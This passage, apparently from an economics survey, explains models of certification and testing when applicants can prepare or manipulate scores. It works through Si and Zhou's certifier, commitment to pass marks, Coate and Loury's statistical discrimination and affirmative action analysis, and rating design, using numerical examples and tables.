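Members of the noisier group are approved less often even though they face a lower standard, and good types in that group are three times as likely to be rejected as those in the other group. This agrees with the classical theory of statistical discrimination, in which groups of equal ability get different results because employers read one group's signals less clearly.

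Yet the certifier earns more from each applicant in group B, since fewer of its bad types try to pass. If it had only one exam place and had to choose a group before seeing any scores, it would invite someone from group B. Si and Zhou call this a reversal of discrimination. They conclude that a disparity at one stage need not be evidence of discrimination or reflect the overall pattern. Someone who saw only the exam results would think the certifier was biased against group B, while someone who saw only the invitations would think it favored group B. The certifier in this model is unbiased and correctly believes that the groups are equally able, whereas in some other theories low expectations discourage a group from acquiring skills.

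The certifier prefers the noisier group when both groups' precisions are high enough that more precision would lower its payoff. If group B's precision were 0.2, none of its members would try, and the certifier would invite group A. If the certifier could commit to a standard in advance, its payoff would never fall as precision rose, so it would have no reason to prefer the noisier group.

Because cost and precision are interchangeable, the same comparison applies to groups that differ in the cost of preparation. Suppose both groups sit the exam with ρ = 1, but each extra point is two and a half times as costly for everyone in group B, perhaps because they have less time to study. Group B's results would match the right-hand column, except that its standard would be 1.9 on the original scale. Members of group B would be approved less often than equally able members of group A, but the certifier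 would still prefer to invite group B.

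## Fixing the standard in advance

When a licensing board announces its pass mark in advance and keeps to it, candidates respond as they would to a mark they had predicted, so the earlier analysis of their effort still applies. The board's problem changes, because it can now use the mark to influence who prepares.

### What the certifier now takes into account

Let L(θ̂) be the loss the certifier would make by approving everyone who does not try. Let q(τ) = 1 − F_ρ(τ) be the chance of passing by luck alone, and p(θ) the chance that type θ passes if it tries. If the certifier announces a standard τ, it can expect a payoff of

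−L(θ̂)q(τ) + ∫_{θ≥θ̂} v(θ)g(θ)p(θ) dθ.

With linear costs, p(θ) does not depend on τ, so the standard matters only through lucky passes and the threshold type. Raising it changes the payoff at the rate

f_ρ(τ)L(θ̂) − v(θ̂)g(θ̂)[p(θ̂) − q(τ)] × dθ̂/dτ.

The part before the minus sign is the benefit from fewer lucky passes. The rest is new and reflects how the standard affects who tries. As the threshold rises, types at the margin stop trying, and their chance of approval drops from p to q. The certifier loses v(θ̂) for each approval lost this way, which is a gain if the type is bad.

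A certifier that sets the standard after seeing scores ignores how the standard affects effort. It instead counts the loss of applicants who tried but would narrowly fail if the standard were raised. Announcing the higher standard in advance removes that loss, because those applicants prepare more.

While the threshold type is bad, both parts of the expression are positive, so the certifier should keep raising the standard until the threshold type is good. Without commitment, some bad types try in the semi-separating equilibrium. Excluding them takes a higher threshold, which requires a higher standard, so the certifier must announce a standard above the one it would otherwise set. Si and Zhou prove that the committed standard is higher and that only good types try.

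The stopping point has a simple form. For the threshold type, the increase in the chance of passing, p − q, equals the cost of trying, ê/θ̂. Differentiating the indifference condition gives dθ̂/dτ = (θ̂/ê)[1 − θ̂f_ρ(τ)]. Multiplying the two leaves 1 − θ̂f_ρ(τ), so the best announced standard satisfies

f_ρ(τ)L(θ̂) = v(θ̂)g(θ̂)[1 − θ̂f_ρ(τ)].

The left side is what a slightly higher standard saves by reducing lucky passes, and the right side is the value of the good types it drives away. If lucky passes are already very rare, the left side is close to zero and the threshold is barely above the break-even type.

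### The running example with an announced standard

With ρ = 1, an applicant who makes no effort has practically no chance of reaching any standard near the best one. The certifier therefore wants type 11 to be the threshold type. That type would choose a safety margin of 1.72 and pass 95.7% of the time, so it is willing to exert effort of 0.957 × 11 = 10.53. Subtracting the margin gives a standard of 8.81.

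| ρ = 1 | Standard set after seeing scores | Standard announced first |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.76 | 8.81 |
| Threshold type | 7.78 | 11.00 |
| Effort of type 13 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Type 13's chance of passing | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Approval rate | 69% | 39% |
| Wrongful approvals, as a share of all applicants | 30% | 0% |
| Wrongful rejections, as a share of all applicants | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Certifier's payoff | 0.286 | 0.774 |
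| Average payoff of applicants | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The standard rises by three points, but good applicants fail no more often than before because each adds three points of effort. The certifier's payoff is 97% of the 0.8 it could get by observing types directly.

This improvement makes applicants worse off. Type 15's payoff falls from 0.46 to 0.26, and types between 7.78 and 11 lose whatever they had gained from trying. Spending on effort falls from about 0.49 to 0.33 of a prize per applicant because fewer people try, but it now equals 85% of the value of the prizes that applicants win, up from 71%.

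The board does not need to find the best standard exactly. A standard of 8 would let in types down to 10.15 and give the board 0.74, and a standard of 10 would discourage good types below 12.24 and give it 0.70. Both values are far above 0.29.

### Why precision now always helps

Si and Zhou also prove that a committed certifier's payoff always rises with precision, so a more precise exam no longer does harm. To see why, suppose the certifier adjusts the standard to keep the same threshold type as precision rises. Fewer of those who try then fail through bad luck, which helps the certifier because they are all good types. Greater precision also makes trying more attractive to the threshold type, so the certifier has to raise the standard relative to the noise to keep that type indifferent. This makes lucky passes rarer, which also helps the certifier. Choosing a new threshold can only raise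 its payoff further.

| Precision ρ | Announced standard | Threshold type | Payoff with an announced standard | Payoff without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 0.595 | 0.573 |
| 0.33 | 6.3 | 11.3 | 0.649 | 0.580 |
| 0.40 | 6.8 | 11.1 | 0.708 | 0.510 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 0.774 | 0.286 |
| No noise (limit) | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.800 | 0.283 |

The certifier gains a great deal from committing to a standard in advance when the exam is precise, but little when it is noisy. At ρ = 0.30, it must discourage about one in seven good types to limit lucky passes, though these are the ones it values least.

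Announcing a standard can also make an otherwise useless exam worthwhile. With ρ = 0.23, the only equilibrium without commitment is pooling, and the certifier earns nothing. If it announced a standard of about 5.2, it could persuade types above 12.8 to try, and it would earn nearly 0.30. At higher precision, announcing the standard removes the pooling equilibrium, because applicants no longer have to guess whether the certifier will reject everyone.

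### The temptation to renege

Suppose the board has announced a mark of 8.81, only good types have prepared for it, and the scores are in. A candidate who scored 8.7 has failed but is almost certainly a good type who was unlucky, because someone who did not prepare would be very unlikely to score that high. Candidates who narrowly miss the mark are worth about 1.9 each to the board, so it would like to pass them.

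Given these efforts, the best cutoff is about 5.40. Applying it would admit almost all the good types and raise the board's payoff from 0.774 to 0.800. If candidates expected such leniency, however, all types above about 7.4 would prepare, including some that would each cause the board a loss of more than 3. Once candidates and the board had adjusted to each other, the standard would settle at 5.76 and the board's payoff at 0.286.

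The board would gain little by breaking its word compared with what it stands to lose. Suppose it examines a new cohort every year and a single breach would permanently destroy candidates' trust in its announced mark. The board would gain 0.026 per applicant once and lose 0.488 in every later year. It would keep its word as long as it valued each year's results at about 5% or more of the previous year's. This assumes that later cohorts learn of the breach. They would probably hear about a lowered pass mark, but discretionary exceptions for near misses are easier to hide.

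### Committing to a precision level instead

A board that cannot commit to a pass mark might be able to commit to a less precise exam. In the running example, it would choose ρ of about 0.32, where its payoff peaks at 0.58. If it could announce a binding standard, it would get 0.77 with an exam of ρ = 1. Si and Zhou show that this ranking holds in general. A certifier that can commit to a standard always wants the most precise exam available, so it gains nothing from being able to commit to precision as well.

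The choice of precision has to be public. If applicants cannot see how precise the exam is, they cannot adjust their effort to the certifier's actual choice. With effort fixed, a more precise score can only help the certifier, so it chooses the highest precision whatever it thinks applicants expect. Applicants anticipate this, and the certifier ends up with the low payoff it wanted to avoid.

A promise to keep the exam noisy is also harder to honour than a promise about the mark. If applicants believe that ρ is 0.33, secretly raising it to 1 increases the certifier's payoff from 0.58 to 0.765, which is seven times the gain from lowering an announced mark. With a new cohort each year and the same loss of trust after a breach, the certifier would keep its promise only if it valued each year's results at least about 39% as much as the previous year's.

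However, some limits on precision need no enforcement. A board that has printed a one-hour paper cannot turn it into a four-hour paper after candidates have prepared. Si and Zhou note that a cost of precision can also keep it limited, since it gives the certifier a reason to stop short of the maximum. They suggest that universities may be limiting precision by giving less weight to standardised tests, but also cite work that attributes test-optional admissions to social pressure.

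### Quotas and contests

A certifier that must approve a fixed number of applicants gains nothing from leniency, because passing one more person means failing another, so it approves the applicants with the highest scores. Si and Zhou suggest that a quota may therefore act as partial commitment, but they don't work out how well it performs.

A quota performs very well in the running example. Suppose ρ = 1 and the board must license 40% of a large population, which matches the share of good types. The cutoff then settles at about 8.7, types above 10.85 try, and the board's payoff is 0.773, almost as high as with the best announced standard. The quota also rules out pooling, because if nobody tried, the 40% with the best luck would pass, and a small effort would be enough to join them.

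Unlike an announced standard, however, a quota depends on the mix of applicants. Suppose that in a weaker year the types range from 4 to 14, so only 30% are good. A mark of 8.81 still attracts only types above 11 and yields a payoff of 0.43. A 40% quota lowers the passing mark until types above about 9.8 try, and the payoff drops to 0.37. The board also has to define the quota as a share of a fixed population. If it were a share of those who choose to apply, applications could unravel, as they can in Adda and Ottaviani's grant model.

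A contest for a single place works in a similar way. Si and Zhou consider two applicants for one job that the employer must fill. Higher types work harder, so the employer wants to hire the applicant with the better score, both before and after it sees the scores. As noise vanishes, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder wins. Type θ's effort approaches

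b(θ) = ∫ tg(t) dt from the lowest type to θ,

which is (θ² − 25)/20 in the running example. That is zero for type 5, 4.8 for type 11 and 10 for type 15. The better applicant always wins, and the employer earns 0.67 per job on average.

This depends on the employer having to hire somebody. If two bad types compete, which happens 36% of the time, the employer has to take one of them. If it could leave the job vacant after seeing the scores, it would want to reject any effort below 4.8, since that would reveal a type below 11. Type 10, who makes an effort of 3.75 in the contest, would then raise it to 4.8 rather than have no chance of the job. Bad types would then copy good ones, as they do in the certification model.

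### When the announced standard should be lower

Commitment raises the standard in Si and Zhou's model, but not in general. In *Testing under information manipulation* (Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, 2023), a manager commits to a standard for candidates who are either fit or unfit. Candidates can make a costly, hidden effort to improve a noisy test result without changing their fitness. The manager's first-order condition again includes terms for how each type's effort responds to the standard. Whether commitment raises or lowers the standard depends on which type's effort responds more and on how common unfit candidates are.

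One of their examples shows why. The test result lies between 0 and 1, and an unfit candidate facing a standard s chooses an effort of s(1 − s). This effort is highest at s = ½ and falls to zero at the extremes, where the candidate is certain to pass or certain to fail. The manager can therefore reduce unfit candidates' effort by moving the standard away from ½ in either direction.

Suppose that only unfit candidates respond to the standard, that fit ones have a fixed readiness of 2/3 on the same scale, and that both kinds of error are equally bad. If there are 0.7 unfit candidates for every fit one, the manager would set a standard of 0.22 without commitment but should announce 0.18, which cuts the effort of unfit candidates from 0.17 to 0.15. If there are 1.3 unfit candidates for every fit one, the manager would set a standard of 0.82 without commitment but should announce 0.88.

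Si and Zhou's certifier faces the second situation, because they assume the average applicant is not worth approving. When unfit candidates are less common, a lower announced standard can make everyone better off, because the manager's errors do less harm and candidates of both types face an easier test.

The pattern reverses if fit candidates are the ones who respond. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun give the example of qualifying exams in graduate schools, where able students can improve a lot by studying and weak ones cannot. If most candidates are unfit, the standard set without commitment is high enough to discourage fit candidates from preparing, so the manager should announce a lower one.

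Felgenhauer and Xu, in *The Face Value of Arguments with and without Manipulation*, reach a related conclusion about research. Raising the quality threshold makes a surprising result harder to find honestly and may encourage manipulation. They therefore argue that, contrary to the usual instinct, methods open to manipulation should face a lower threshold than other methods.

Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun also let the manager ask candidates for their type before the test. In the best scheme of this kind, the manager tests only those who say they are fit and gives those who admit to being unfit a small chance of acceptance without a test. Unfit candidates take this offer because it saves them the effort of preparing. The manager does better than with an announced standard alone because unfit candidates no longer take the test.

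### Committing to a scoring rule or a test

Some decisions, such as setting an interest rate or a search ranking, are a matter of degree and have no pass mark. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik study a designer who commits to the weight β that a decision gives to an agent's data x. Agents again choose x = η + mβγ, where η is the agent's natural action and mβγ is manipulation, which grows with gaming ability γ. The designer wants to minimize the squared difference between the decision and η.

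If η and γ are independent, each with a variance of 1, and m = 1, a regression of η on x gives a coefficient of 1/(1 + β²). Without commitment, the designer keeps revising the weight β until it equals this coefficient, at 0.68. With commitment, it minimises (1 − β)² + β⁴ and chooses 0.59. The regression coefficient is then 0.74, so the designer has committed to a lower weight than it would like to use afterwards. Commitment reduces its average loss from 0.318 to 0.289.

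Reducing β slightly from 0.68 does almost no direct harm, because 0.68 is the best weight for the data that agents produce in response to it. But even a small reduction discourages gaming, which makes the data more informative. The same logic makes a slightly higher standard attractive in the certification model, although the certifier discourages manipulation by demanding more, whereas Frankel and Kartik's designer does so by putting less weight on the data. Frankel and Kartik point out that their result can reverse if the designer cares enough about gaming ability itself, as an employer might if the ability to prepare for a test also helps on the job.

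Frankel and Kartik also observe that competition between designers can make commitment impossible. A bank that deliberately underused credit data would lose out to banks that used it fully. Certifiers competing for applicants are similarly tempted to use all the information they have, although competition among applicants for a place helps a certifier keep its commitment. Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention could improve outcomes in such markets.

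A designer could go further and commit to the whole test, including deliberate randomness. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, use the example of vehicle emissions, where manufacturers have installed devices that reduce emissions only during testing. A car's "state" is the legal limit minus its true emissions, so the regulator wants to approve states of zero or more. The manufacturer can make one state look like another, at a cost that rises with the distance between them.

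The best test sets an "operational" standard ŝ above zero and gives every car that appears to meet it a probability p of approval. For a car that appears to fall short, the probability is p minus the cost of faking the rest of the way to ŝ, or zero if the difference is negative. The manufacturer then gains nothing by faking. In the equilibrium that the regulator prefers, makers of compliant cars fake their way up to ŝ anyway, and makers of noncompliant cars do not.

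For example, suppose that states are spread evenly between −5 and 5, and that faking costs 0.25 of the value of approval per unit of distance. The regulator can set ŝ = 4 and p = 1. Faking a 4 costs a car at zero exactly the value of approval, and would cost any car below zero more than that, so the regulator approves all the compliant cars and no others. If faking costs only 0.15 per unit, some noncompliant cars could gain by faking even the highest possible standard, 5. A car at −1 could do so at a cost of 0.9, so the regulator has to approve it 10% of the time to keep it from faking. If the cost of faking is lower still, Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the regulator should also lower p below 1, and so reject some compliant cars.

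As in Si and Zhou's model, the standard rises above the certifier's true requirement, and good types spend resources to meet it. Perez-Richet and Skreta add that the regulator needs to commit only to the test. It could decide on approval afterwards and would still follow the test's recommendation, because the test reports only "approve" or "reject", not how close a car came to the standard.

A licensing board could use the same device. In the running example with ρ = 1, suppose an independent examiner applies the mark of 8.81 and tells the board only who passed. Almost all the candidates who failed made no effort, so they are worth −2.9 on average and the board prefers to reject them. Because the board can't identify the near misses, it has no reason to renege, as long as the examiner keeps to the mark and keeps the scores secret.

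### Learning over time without commitment

Caring about future cohorts made it easier for the board to keep its promise about a pass mark, but patience can have the opposite effect when a principal watches the same agent over time. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2022) studies a principal who observes a noisy measure of an agent's performance and decides when to end the relationship. The agent knows its own type and can secretly inflate the measure at a cost. The principal makes no commitments, so there is no announced standard.

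Ekmekci and colleagues find that too much transparency can inhibit learning because the agent manipulates the measure. Si and Zhou explain that high precision gives a bad type strong incentives to imitate a good one. Expected performance often spikes shortly before the principal ends the relationship, so a sudden improvement can be a bad sign. As both players become extremely patient, the principal learns nothing useful from the measure.

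## When effort improves what is certified

In the models so far, effort raised an applicant's score without making the applicant more qualified. This section instead assumes that effort makes applicants qualified, as when a nursing student learns to calculate doses. Whether applicants are qualified is therefore no longer fixed before they prepare. The number who deserve a licence depends on how many prepare, which depends on the standard. The certifier, in turn, sets the standard according to how many applicants it thinks prepared.

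### Coate and Loury's model

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, studied this circle in a labour market. Employers act as the certifier and decide which workers to assign to a demanding, better-paid job. A worker becomes qualified for the job only by making a costly investment, such as working hard at school. The cost c varies between workers, and H(c) is the share of workers whose cost is c or less. Getting the job is worth 1 to every worker, qualified or not. An employer gains G by assigning a qualified worker to the job and loses L by assigning an unqualified one.

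Workers decide whether to invest before they meet an employer. The employer then sees a noisy score, which has density f_q if the worker is qualified and f_u if not. Higher scores are better news, in the sense of the monotone likelihood ratio property. If the employer believes that a share π of workers are qualified, it assigns a worker with score s to the job when

π f_q(s) G ≥ (1 − π) f_u(s) L.

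This gives a standard τ(π), which falls as π rises. An employer who expects most workers to be qualified accepts weaker evidence that any one of them is.

A worker who faces the standard τ passes with probability 1 − F_q(τ) after investing and 1 − F_u(τ) otherwise, where F_q and F_u are the distribution functions of the two scores. Investing therefore raises the chance of passing by

D(τ) = F_u(τ) − F_q(τ),

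and a worker invests if c is no greater than D(τ). As with the all-or-nothing effort considered earlier, D is small when the standard is very low or very high and largest in between.

In equilibrium the employers' belief has to be correct:

π = H(D(τ(π))).

Coate and Loury show that the equation has at least two solutions with some investment, as well as one in which nobody invests, if the prize is large enough or the employer's gain is large enough relative to its loss.

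### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Suppose scores are normal with variance 1 and a mean of 2 for qualified workers and 0 for unqualified workers. Costs are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 of the prize, and the employer's gain and loss are both 1. The standard is then 1 − ½ ln(π/(1 − π)).

| Share employers believe to be qualified | Standard | Rise in the chance of passing from investing | Share who invest |
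|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.95 | 0.17 | 0% |
| 2.8% | 2.77 | 0.22 | 2.8% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.44 | 40% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 80% |
| 72% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 72% |
| 90% | −0.10 | 0.44 | 40% |

Employers' belief about the share of workers who are qualified matches the outcome at 72%, 2.8% and zero. At zero, employers think that nobody is qualified and reject everyone, so no worker has a reason to invest. The pooling equilibrium in Si and Zhou's model is self-fulfilling in the same way.

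Overly optimistic beliefs fail just as overly pessimistic ones do. If employers thought 90% of workers were qualified, they would set a standard so easy that workers who didn't invest would still pass 54% of the time, so only 40% would invest.

To see which equilibria are likely to last, Coate and Loury assume that employers base each period's belief on the share of workers who were qualified in the previous period. In the example, a belief of 3.5% leads 9% of workers to invest, then 35%, then 77%, after which the share oscillates around 72% and slowly settles there. A belief of 2.6% leads 1% to invest, and then nobody. The equilibrium at 2.8% is therefore unstable and separates the two outcomes.

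Two groups of workers with the same costs and the same score distributions can end up in different equilibria. Employers who can see which group a worker belongs to would then set a standard of 0.53 for one group and reject everyone in the other, and experience would confirm their expectations about both. These groups differ only because employers expect them to, unlike groups whose scores differ in precision.

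Coate and Loury point out that even an employer who understood all this could not fix it alone. Workers invest before they know which employer they will meet, so one employer's more generous standard doesn't change their incentives and just lets in unqualified workers. Employers would have to act together, or a government would have to intervene. An employer dealing with its own long-term staff is better placed, because it can try a different promotion standard and see how they respond.

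### Useful effort and wasteful effort

Coate and Loury find that employers and workers are both better off in equilibria where more workers invest, because employers meet a better pool and workers face an easier standard. In the example's 72% equilibrium, the employer earns 0.58 per worker and the average worker earns 0.45 after paying for any investment. Both earn nothing when nobody invests.

When effort was wasteful, the applicant who was just willing to try in the semi-separating equilibrium was a bad type, whose effort harmed the certifier. Here, when a worker who is just willing to invest does so, the employer's expected loss on that worker becomes an expected gain. At a standard of 0.53, the loss is 0.30 and the gain is 0.93. Workers ignore this benefit to the employer, so too few invest.

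Because the certifier welcomes new entrants, precision no longer harms it in this example. If the noise were twice as large (ρ = ½), nobody would invest in any equilibrium. If it were half as large (ρ = 2), 99% of workers would invest in the best equilibrium and the employer's payoff would be 0.99, compared with 0.58 at ρ = 1. But when almost everyone is qualified, a slight change in the employer's belief moves the standard a long way, so an employer that based its belief entirely on the last cohort would overshoot. The market would settle at 99% only if beliefs adjusted gradually.

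Commitment still helps the certifier. In the example, an employer, or a licensing board in the same position, would choose a standard of about 0.87 instead of 0.53 if it could commit to one in advance. The share who invest would rise from 72% to 80%, and the certifier's payoff from 0.58 to 0.66. Commitment would also remove the equilibrium in which nobody invests. The certifier would still be tempted to renege, because once 80% have invested, it would prefer to pass everyone above about 0.31.

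The announced standard is higher here because the certifier believes that most applicants are qualified and would otherwise be too lenient to motivate them. Investing has the largest effect on the chance of passing when the standard is 1. If the certifier believed that fewer than half were qualified, its standard would otherwise be above 1, and it should announce a lower one. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun describe a similar case, in which only able graduate students respond to a qualifying exam.

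### Requiring equal approval rates

Coate and Loury asked whether affirmative action could move a group out of a bad equilibrium. A regulator that could see every score could require one standard for both groups, and the difference in investment would disappear. Regulators usually see only who got the job, so Coate and Loury model the policy as a requirement to assign both groups to the better job at the same rate.

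Equal treatment at the 72% equilibrium satisfies this requirement, and once employers reach it, the government can drop the policy without any effect. But employers may also comply while still thinking badly of one group. Suppose that group is a small minority, so employers keep their standard of 0.53 for everyone else and approve 75% of them. If they believe that only 14% of the minority are qualified, they must lower the minority's standard to −0.56 to approve 75% of them too. At that standard, an unqualified worker passes 71% of the time and a qualified one 99% of the time. That difference makes qualifying worthwhile only for workers with a cost below 0.28, who make up 14% of the group, just as employers believed.

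Coate and Loury call such an outcome patronising. Minority workers hold good jobs at the same rate as everyone else, but employers correctly believe that they are less qualified, and their rate would fall if the policy ended. In the example, investment has at least risen from zero to 14%, but in other cases the policy widens the gap in qualifications.

They also show that such outcomes cannot occur if raising the standard always reduces the share of workers who pass, even after allowing for its effect on investment. The example violates this condition. As the standard rises from −0.1 to 0.6, the pass rate rises from 72% to 75%, because the extra workers who invest outnumber those whom the stricter standard excludes. The condition is likely to hold if the score is a weak signal of who invested, or if the average worker would find investment unprofitable even at the standard that most encourages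 it. Coate and Loury think that rewarding workers directly for getting better jobs would be more reliable than pressing employers to promote them. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, tested the two possible outcomes in the laboratory.

The claim that a discriminatory equilibrium is bad for everyone depends on the employer's test being fixed. In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, Echenique and Li (2022) let an employer choose how closely to examine two workers competing for one promotion, where closer examination costs more. Effort makes a worker more likely to be highly productive but doesn't guarantee it, and the employer chooses how noisy its information about productivity is.

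In Echenique and Li's numerical example, one worker is productive with probability 0.8 and the other, who makes less effort, with probability 0.6. The employer promotes the first worker 98% of the time when that worker is more productive, 74% of the time when the two are equal, and 9% of the time when the second is more productive. Because it favours the first worker in a tie, the employer does not have to distinguish a tie from a clear win, and its expected revenue is 0.90, compared with 0.92 under free and perfect information. The favoured worker also gains more from effort, which sustains the arrangement. When attention is moderately costly, this can be the employer's most profitable equilibrium, because treating the workers alike would lead neither to make an effort. In the model, requiring the employer to promote both groups at the same rate removes the discriminatory equilibria and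 creates no patronising ones.

### Pass-fail certificates or finer ratings

A designer who is able to commit can choose how much to disclose as well as where to set the pass mark, from publishing exact scores to reporting only a pass or a fail. In *Optimal Quality Certification*, Zapechelnyuk (2020) found that, under standard assumptions, simple systems lead producers to supply the best quality. One such system is pass-fail. Another is quality assurance, in which the certifier discloses the quality of products that meet a minimum standard and keeps the rest off the market.

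The prize is no longer fixed in this setting, because buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth given its rating. There is also no noise, since the producer chooses quality exactly and the certifier measures it exactly. A producer who aims to pass therefore does just enough to pass, so buyers can infer the quality of a product that passes. Zapechelnyuk solves this as a delegation problem, in which the certifier in effect chooses the quality levels from which producers pick.

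Xiao (2026), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, extends this analysis to show how the choice between the two systems depends on the distribution of ability. Suppose that producing quality q costs type θ an amount q²/(2θ), and that types again range from 5 to 15. If buyers see quality exactly, type θ produces θ. If the certifier discloses quality only when it is at least 10, type 5 is just willing to produce 10, since doing so costs 10 and earns a price of 10. Types between 5 and 10 then all produce 10, and higher types still produce θ. The minimum therefore raises the quality of weaker producers without driving any out.

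A higher minimum would exclude some weak producers but make others put in more effort. The next table gives average quality for three distributions of types, counting an excluded producer's quality as zero. The density rises linearly from zero at type 5 in the rising case and falls linearly to zero at type 15 in the falling case.

| Density of types | Exact quality always disclosed | Disclosed above a minimum of 10 | Best pass-fail rule |
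|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 11.7 | 12.1 | 15.2 (mark of 18.7) |
| Even | 10.0 | 11.3 | 11.3 (mark of 15) |
| Falling | 8.3 | 10.4 | 10.0 (mark of 10) |

When strong producers are plentiful, the certifier does best with a pass mark so high that even type 15, who would otherwise produce 15, must produce more than that to pass. This excludes the weakest 19% of producers. When weak producers are plentiful, the certifier would lose too much by excluding them, so it sets a minimum that everyone can meet and lets the strong ones show how far they exceed it. A pass-fail rule would make no use of the strong producers' willingness to do more.

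Xiao explains the pattern with a small change to a system of full disclosure. Suppose the certifier stops distinguishing between qualities from 11 up to 13 and rates them all as 11. Type 12 is indifferent between producing 11 and 13, so types between 11 and 12 now produce 11, and types between 12 and 13 produce 13. On average, quality falls by half a unit in the lower group and rises by half a unit in the upper group. The change therefore raises average quality if the upper group is larger and lowers it if the lower group is larger. With an even distribution, the two effects cancel, which is why every minimum between 10 and 15 gives the same average in the middle row.

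Zapechelnyuk showed that, among ratings without randomness, disclosure above a minimum is optimal whenever the density of types has a single peak. A pass-fail rule does equally well if the highest minimum the weakest type would accept is at least as high as anything the strongest type would produce unprompted. With the quadratic cost, this requires the strongest type to be at most twice the weakest. Xiao adds that pass-fail is also optimal whenever the density is increasing, however wide the range of types.

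The certifier might also randomise, for instance by drawing the pass mark at random after producers have chosen their quality. Xiao finds that this cannot help if the density is rising or log-concave, which covers all three rows of the table. It does help if the density falls and middling types are scarcer than both weak and strong ones. The certifier can then give a seal to every product that meets the minimum and publish detailed results for only some of them. Weak producers who just meet the minimum benefit from sharing a seal with better ones, so the certifier can require higher quality from them. Strong producers want to stand out, so they invest more when detailed publication is more likely for the best products, while those in the middle invest less.

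### Selection without payments

A place at a university or a licence from a licensing board is worth about as much to a weak applicant as to a strong one, regardless of market beliefs about the applicant. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (Augias and Perez-Richet, 2023) studies a principal who awards such a prize, commits to a selection rule, and cannot charge or pay applicants. An applicant starts with a type θ and can raise it to t at a cost of γ(t − θ)²/2. The principal values t for its own sake and observes it without noise, but does not observe θ.

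In the running example, types are spread evenly from 5 to 15 and the principal breaks even on 11. If selection is worth 1 to the applicant and γ is ½, nobody will improve by more than two units, and the best pass mark is 13. Applicants who start between 11 and 13 improve to 13, and those above 13 do nothing. The principal earns 1.0 per applicant, more than the maximum of 0.8 when effort could not improve anyone.

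A principal that could not commit would get only that 0.8. Once applicants had invested, it would accept anyone at 11 or above, so applicants would aim for 11 and no higher. Augias and Perez-Richet show that the principal does not need to commit if an intermediary that shares its aims controls the information. In the example, the intermediary would report only whether an applicant had reached 13, as the licensing board's independent examiner did with its pass mark.

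Augias and Perez-Richet find that a plain pass-fail rule is optimal if the density of types falls over the relevant range. A pass mark gives applicants who are already above it no reason to improve. Making selection more likely the further an applicant exceeds the minimum would encourage the strongest applicants, but it would also turn away some who had invested and discourage weaker applicants who would have worked to reach a fixed mark. When the density falls, these losses always outweigh the gain. A falling density also lowers the best mark, so in the example it would be below 13 and some applicants who started below 11 would qualify.

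When the cost of effort, γ, rises from ½ to 2, nobody will improve by more than one unit, the best mark falls from 13 to 12, and the principal's payoff falls from 1.0 to 0.85. Augias and Perez-Richet prove that higher costs always lower both the best mark and the payoff, and exclude more applicants at the bottom. In Si and Zhou's model with a precise exam, by contrast, higher costs helped the certifier. A board deciding whether to subsidise preparation courses would need to know whether the courses improve professional skill or only exam performance.

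Augias and Perez-Richet find that, among applicants who work to reach the mark, higher costs hurt those who start furthest from it and help those who start close. The mark falls when costs rise, and for applicants who start close, this saves more than the higher costs add.

### Testing inputs, outputs or both

A certifier may be able to observe at least part of an agent's effort. The quality standard ISO 9001 certifies a firm's procedures and training, while the ENERGY STAR label certifies how much electricity an appliance uses. In *Inputs or Outputs*, Camboni and Carnehl (2025) ask whether a designer who wants to maximise output should test input or output. An agent with productivity λ who exerts effort e produces λe, and the market pays for expected output. The test measures input and output without noise, but agents can hide part of what they have done.

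A test of output lets talented agents pass with little effort, even though their effort would produce the most. This weakens the case for testing output, which seems the natural choice because the market and the designer care only about output. Suppose λ is spread evenly between 1 and 3 and effort e costs e²/2. The best pass-fail test of output has a pass mark of 8. Agents with λ above 2 pass, but type 3 puts in only 2.7 while type 2 puts in 4. Average output is 4.

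If the designer instead certifies everyone who provides an input of 4, and the market expects all agents to do so, a pass is worth the average output of 8. The input also costs 8, so every agent is just willing to provide it, and average output doubles to 8. Camboni and Carnehl prove that a pure input test is best for a designer who can count on the most favourable equilibrium.

But passing an input test does not guarantee any level of output. The market might believe that only the least productive agents would pass. A pass would then be worth 4, nobody would pay 8 for it, and no one would invest, so nothing would correct the market's belief. This is the same trap as in Coate and Loury's labour market, except that here it arises without noise.

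A designer who fears this outcome should combine the two kinds of test. In the best pass-fail design, an agent can pass with a high output, whatever the input, or with a lower output and enough input. In the example, the designer could pass anyone who produces 9.4, and anyone who produces at least 5 with an input of at least 4. A pass is then worth at least 5. Type 3 agents can produce 9.4 at a cost of 4.9, so they will invest even if the market values a pass at only 5. Their investment raises the value of a pass above 5, which draws in the next most productive agents, and so on down to about type 1.25. This test has only one equilibrium, with an average output of about 7. That is one unit less than under the pure input test, but the designer no longer risks getting no output.

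The logic of Camboni and Carnehl's result still holds when the designer can award many grades instead of a single pass, and when productivity adds to effort instead of multiplying it. But it requires an input that the designer can verify, such as hours of attendance at a course rather than attention during those hours.

### When luck affects the result

In the designs of Zapechelnyuk, Xiao, Augias and Perez-Richet, and Camboni and Carnehl, an agent can hit a mark exactly. When luck also affects the score, there may be no reason to use a pass mark. Saeedi and Shourideh (2020), in *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, study an intermediary that sees a noisy indicator of effort and decides how much of it to reveal to a market that pays for expected value. They find that if higher values of the indicator are always stronger evidence of effort, publishing it in full produces more effort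 than any coarser rating.

Suppose that quality equals effort plus standard normal luck, and that the intermediary observes quality. With full disclosure, an extra unit of effort raises the agent's expected pay by one unit. The best pass-fail rule sets the threshold at average quality. Products that pass are then worth 0.80 more than average and those that fail 0.80 less, so passing adds 1.60 to the agent's pay. Extra effort raises the chance of passing at a rate of 0.40 per unit, so the reward for effort is 0.40 × 1.60, or 0.64. The reward is smaller than under full disclosure because all products that pass earn the same pay, as do all that fail, so quality differences within each group go unrewarded.

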